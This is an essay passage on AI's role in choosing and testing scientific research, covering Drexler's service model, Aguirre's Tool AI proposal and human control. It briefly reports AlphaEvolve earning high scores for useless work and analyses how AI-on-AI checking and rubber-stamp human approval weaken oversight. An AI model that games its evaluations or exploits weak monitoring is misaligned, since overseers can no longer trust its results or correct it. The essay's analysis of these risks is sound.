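Researchers at Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimated that another researcher would agree with the resulting preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have been only slightly better than chance.

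*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches.

Both tests score models against human choices, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. With agreement at 60%, this is probably not happening yet, but as models improve, tests like these will become worse at distinguishing good judgement from bad.

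Scientists already consult AI about what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked for directions to explore, but for specific research questions they usually supplied the idea and had the model refine or evaluate it. They chose this division of labour, and some may have done so simply because they enjoy coming up with ideas.

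### The queue for the laboratory

Each of these systems worked on problems where a computer could score the results. In most of science, someone has to test the idea on real cells, materials or patients. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

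A backlog grows whenever ideas arrive faster than a laboratory can test them. If the laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and AI raises the supply from 10 to 15, the backlog grows by five a month, however good the ideas are. AI can also have only a modest effect on the speed of the whole project. If laboratory work takes 60% of the time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project runs about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6).

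AI output needs checking. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) reports that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. Hall also notes that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The answers are also impressions, since nobody counted hypotheses.

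The backlog is a poor measure of how much science needs people. Some of the delay would be the same for a robot, because cells take days to grow and patients take years to follow up. Another part comes from handling physical things, which AI may eventually do. The Stanford researcher James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can so far run only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

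In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says he expects people to keep checking results "at least in the short and medium term". He notes that clinical tests, replication and expert judgement are central to science. Of these, only expert judgement obviously has to come from a person today, since clinical trials need people as patients rather than as checkers. There is strong evidence that science will keep needing real-world tests, but weaker evidence that people will have to arrange them.

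### Drexler's services that build services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described what might happen if AI took over one piece of AI development after another. He thought in terms of services, each of which does a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developing AI consists of tasks, such as designing networks, preparing data and testing results.
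2. AI services can automate these tasks one at a time.
3. Once they have automated most of them, AI services can develop new AI services on request.
4. A collection that can produce a service for any task is as capable as a general intelligence, although no single part has to be general or pursue goals of its own.

Drexler argued that people would not need autonomous general agents to get the benefits of advanced AI, but he did not say that nobody would build them.

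The model also bears on Chollet's view that a bundle of narrow programs is as narrow as its parts. If one of the programs can develop a new program for an unfamiliar task, the bundle can take on tasks that nobody prepared it for. The narrowness of the parts is then a poor guide to how general the bundle is.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, objected in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) that Drexler had mostly neglected foundation (general-purpose) models in his report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS). As Barnett read the report, developers would train a separate system for each task, which becomes very wasteful when training is expensive. If a thousand services cost $10 million each to train from scratch, the total is $10 billion. A shared model that costs $1 billion, plus $100,000 to adapt it to each task, comes to $1.1 billion. In Barnett's view, the shared model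 is then the general system, because it can transfer what it has learned to almost any job, as a person can.

Drexler published his own update a few weeks later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He conceded that language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated, but thought his abstract picture still fitted well. He has a point, because services can share a model and still have separate jobs. In TasteVal, one model proposed experiments, another carried them out, and others monitored the messages between them.

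Barnett's point has held up better as a description of how developers build AI. The shared model does the work that Drexler assigned to the collection of services, and separating the jobs has no obvious performance advantage. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both the research and the programming, its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it had a separate programmer, a difference well within the margin of error. The combined version cost about half as much, so anyone who wants bounded services for safety may have to pay extra.

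### Aguirre's case for building tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that people should accept that drawback. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reads "AGI" as autonomous general intelligence and treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. AlphaFold is highly capable at one task and has no autonomy. A self-driving car combines autonomy with skill, but only at driving. Aguirre thinks that people can manage systems with one or two of these properties, but that systems strong in all three are dangerous because they could replace people altogether and nobody knows how to control them.

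Aguirre therefore proposes building "Tool AI" instead of such systems. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run any one system, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties. Narrower, weaker or more passive systems would face lighter rules. He expects tools to provide most of the benefits people hope for from AI, including new medicines and faster science.

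AlphaFold and the weather models are good evidence that narrow tools can be extremely valuable, but a company or country that gives its systems more autonomy may outcompete one that doesn't. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents beat tools because they can act without waiting for a person and learn better by choosing their own experiments. TasteVal gives some support to the claim about learning, since choosing experiments well more than halved the computing time. Aguirre's answer is that governments could enforce a shared limit because very few companies make advanced chips, and that nobody wins a race to build something they cannot control. The limit would depend on rival governments agreeing, and it would fail if developers learned to reach the same capability with far less computing power.

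Narrow tools can also do great harm when people misuse them. In 2022 a small drug-discovery company reported that it had altered its molecule-designing program to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours the program had proposed 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent. It had no autonomy and did what its users asked, so the case shows that a tool can be dangerous even under human control. This does not refute Aguirre's proposal, which is mainly about losing control of AI.

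Another objection is that generality is useful. General-purpose models replaced specialist systems at the Mathematical Olympiad within a year, and they spare people from designing a new system for each task. Aguirre can reply that his proposal permits general models without autonomy, such as a chatbot that only answers questions. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists use language models and specialised models for largely different jobs, so a world with both kinds of tool is realistic, at least for science in 2026. But autonomy is easy to add. The same language model can answer a single question or run experiments for five days, depending on the ordinary software around it, and a limit on computing power would not separate those two uses.

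### Dependence and control

Aguirre wants people to remain in control of AI, which is different from AI depending on them. A system depends on people if it would stop working, or stop improving, without their contributions. People control it if they can decide what it does, notice when it does something else, and correct or stop it.

Dependence and control can exist without each other. A factory can depend on an electricity company that has no say in what it makes. A thermostat can run for years without help, and anyone in the room can turn it off. AlphaEvolve depended completely on evaluation functions that people wrote, yet some of its programs got high scores from them for useless work.

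AI's dependence on humans can also become a formality. Suppose a laboratory requires a scientist to approve every experiment an AI proposes. The scientist can read ten proposals a day carefully, but a thousand in an eight-hour day would leave about 29 seconds for each. The AI would still need the scientist's signature, but the scientist would no longer decide very much. Utah's staged supervision of AI prescriptions is meant to avoid this by moving from approval of every prescription to checks on a sample as evidence accumulates, which keeps the checking within what a doctor can do.

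Having AI do the checking can work if the checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and the checker misses one error in ten, 0.5% of the results contain an uncaught error. If the checker shares most of the system's blind spots and misses eight errors in ten, the figure is 4%, little better than the 5% with no check. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to expect shared blind spots. People are slower and also make many mistakes, but their mistakes are more likely to differ from the system's.

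The case for a lasting human role is strongest in choosing goals, and it doesn't depend on any weakness of AI. A model may become better than scientists at predicting which project will succeed, but whether a cure for a rare disease matters more than a slightly better treatment for a common one depends on what people value. People can reasonably want to decide that themselves. A sufficiently good model could perhaps predict their decision, though it would still need information from them about what they want. But a prediction doesn't give them a chance to change their minds. People keep this control only if they arrange to, because the technology doesn't force developers to consult them.
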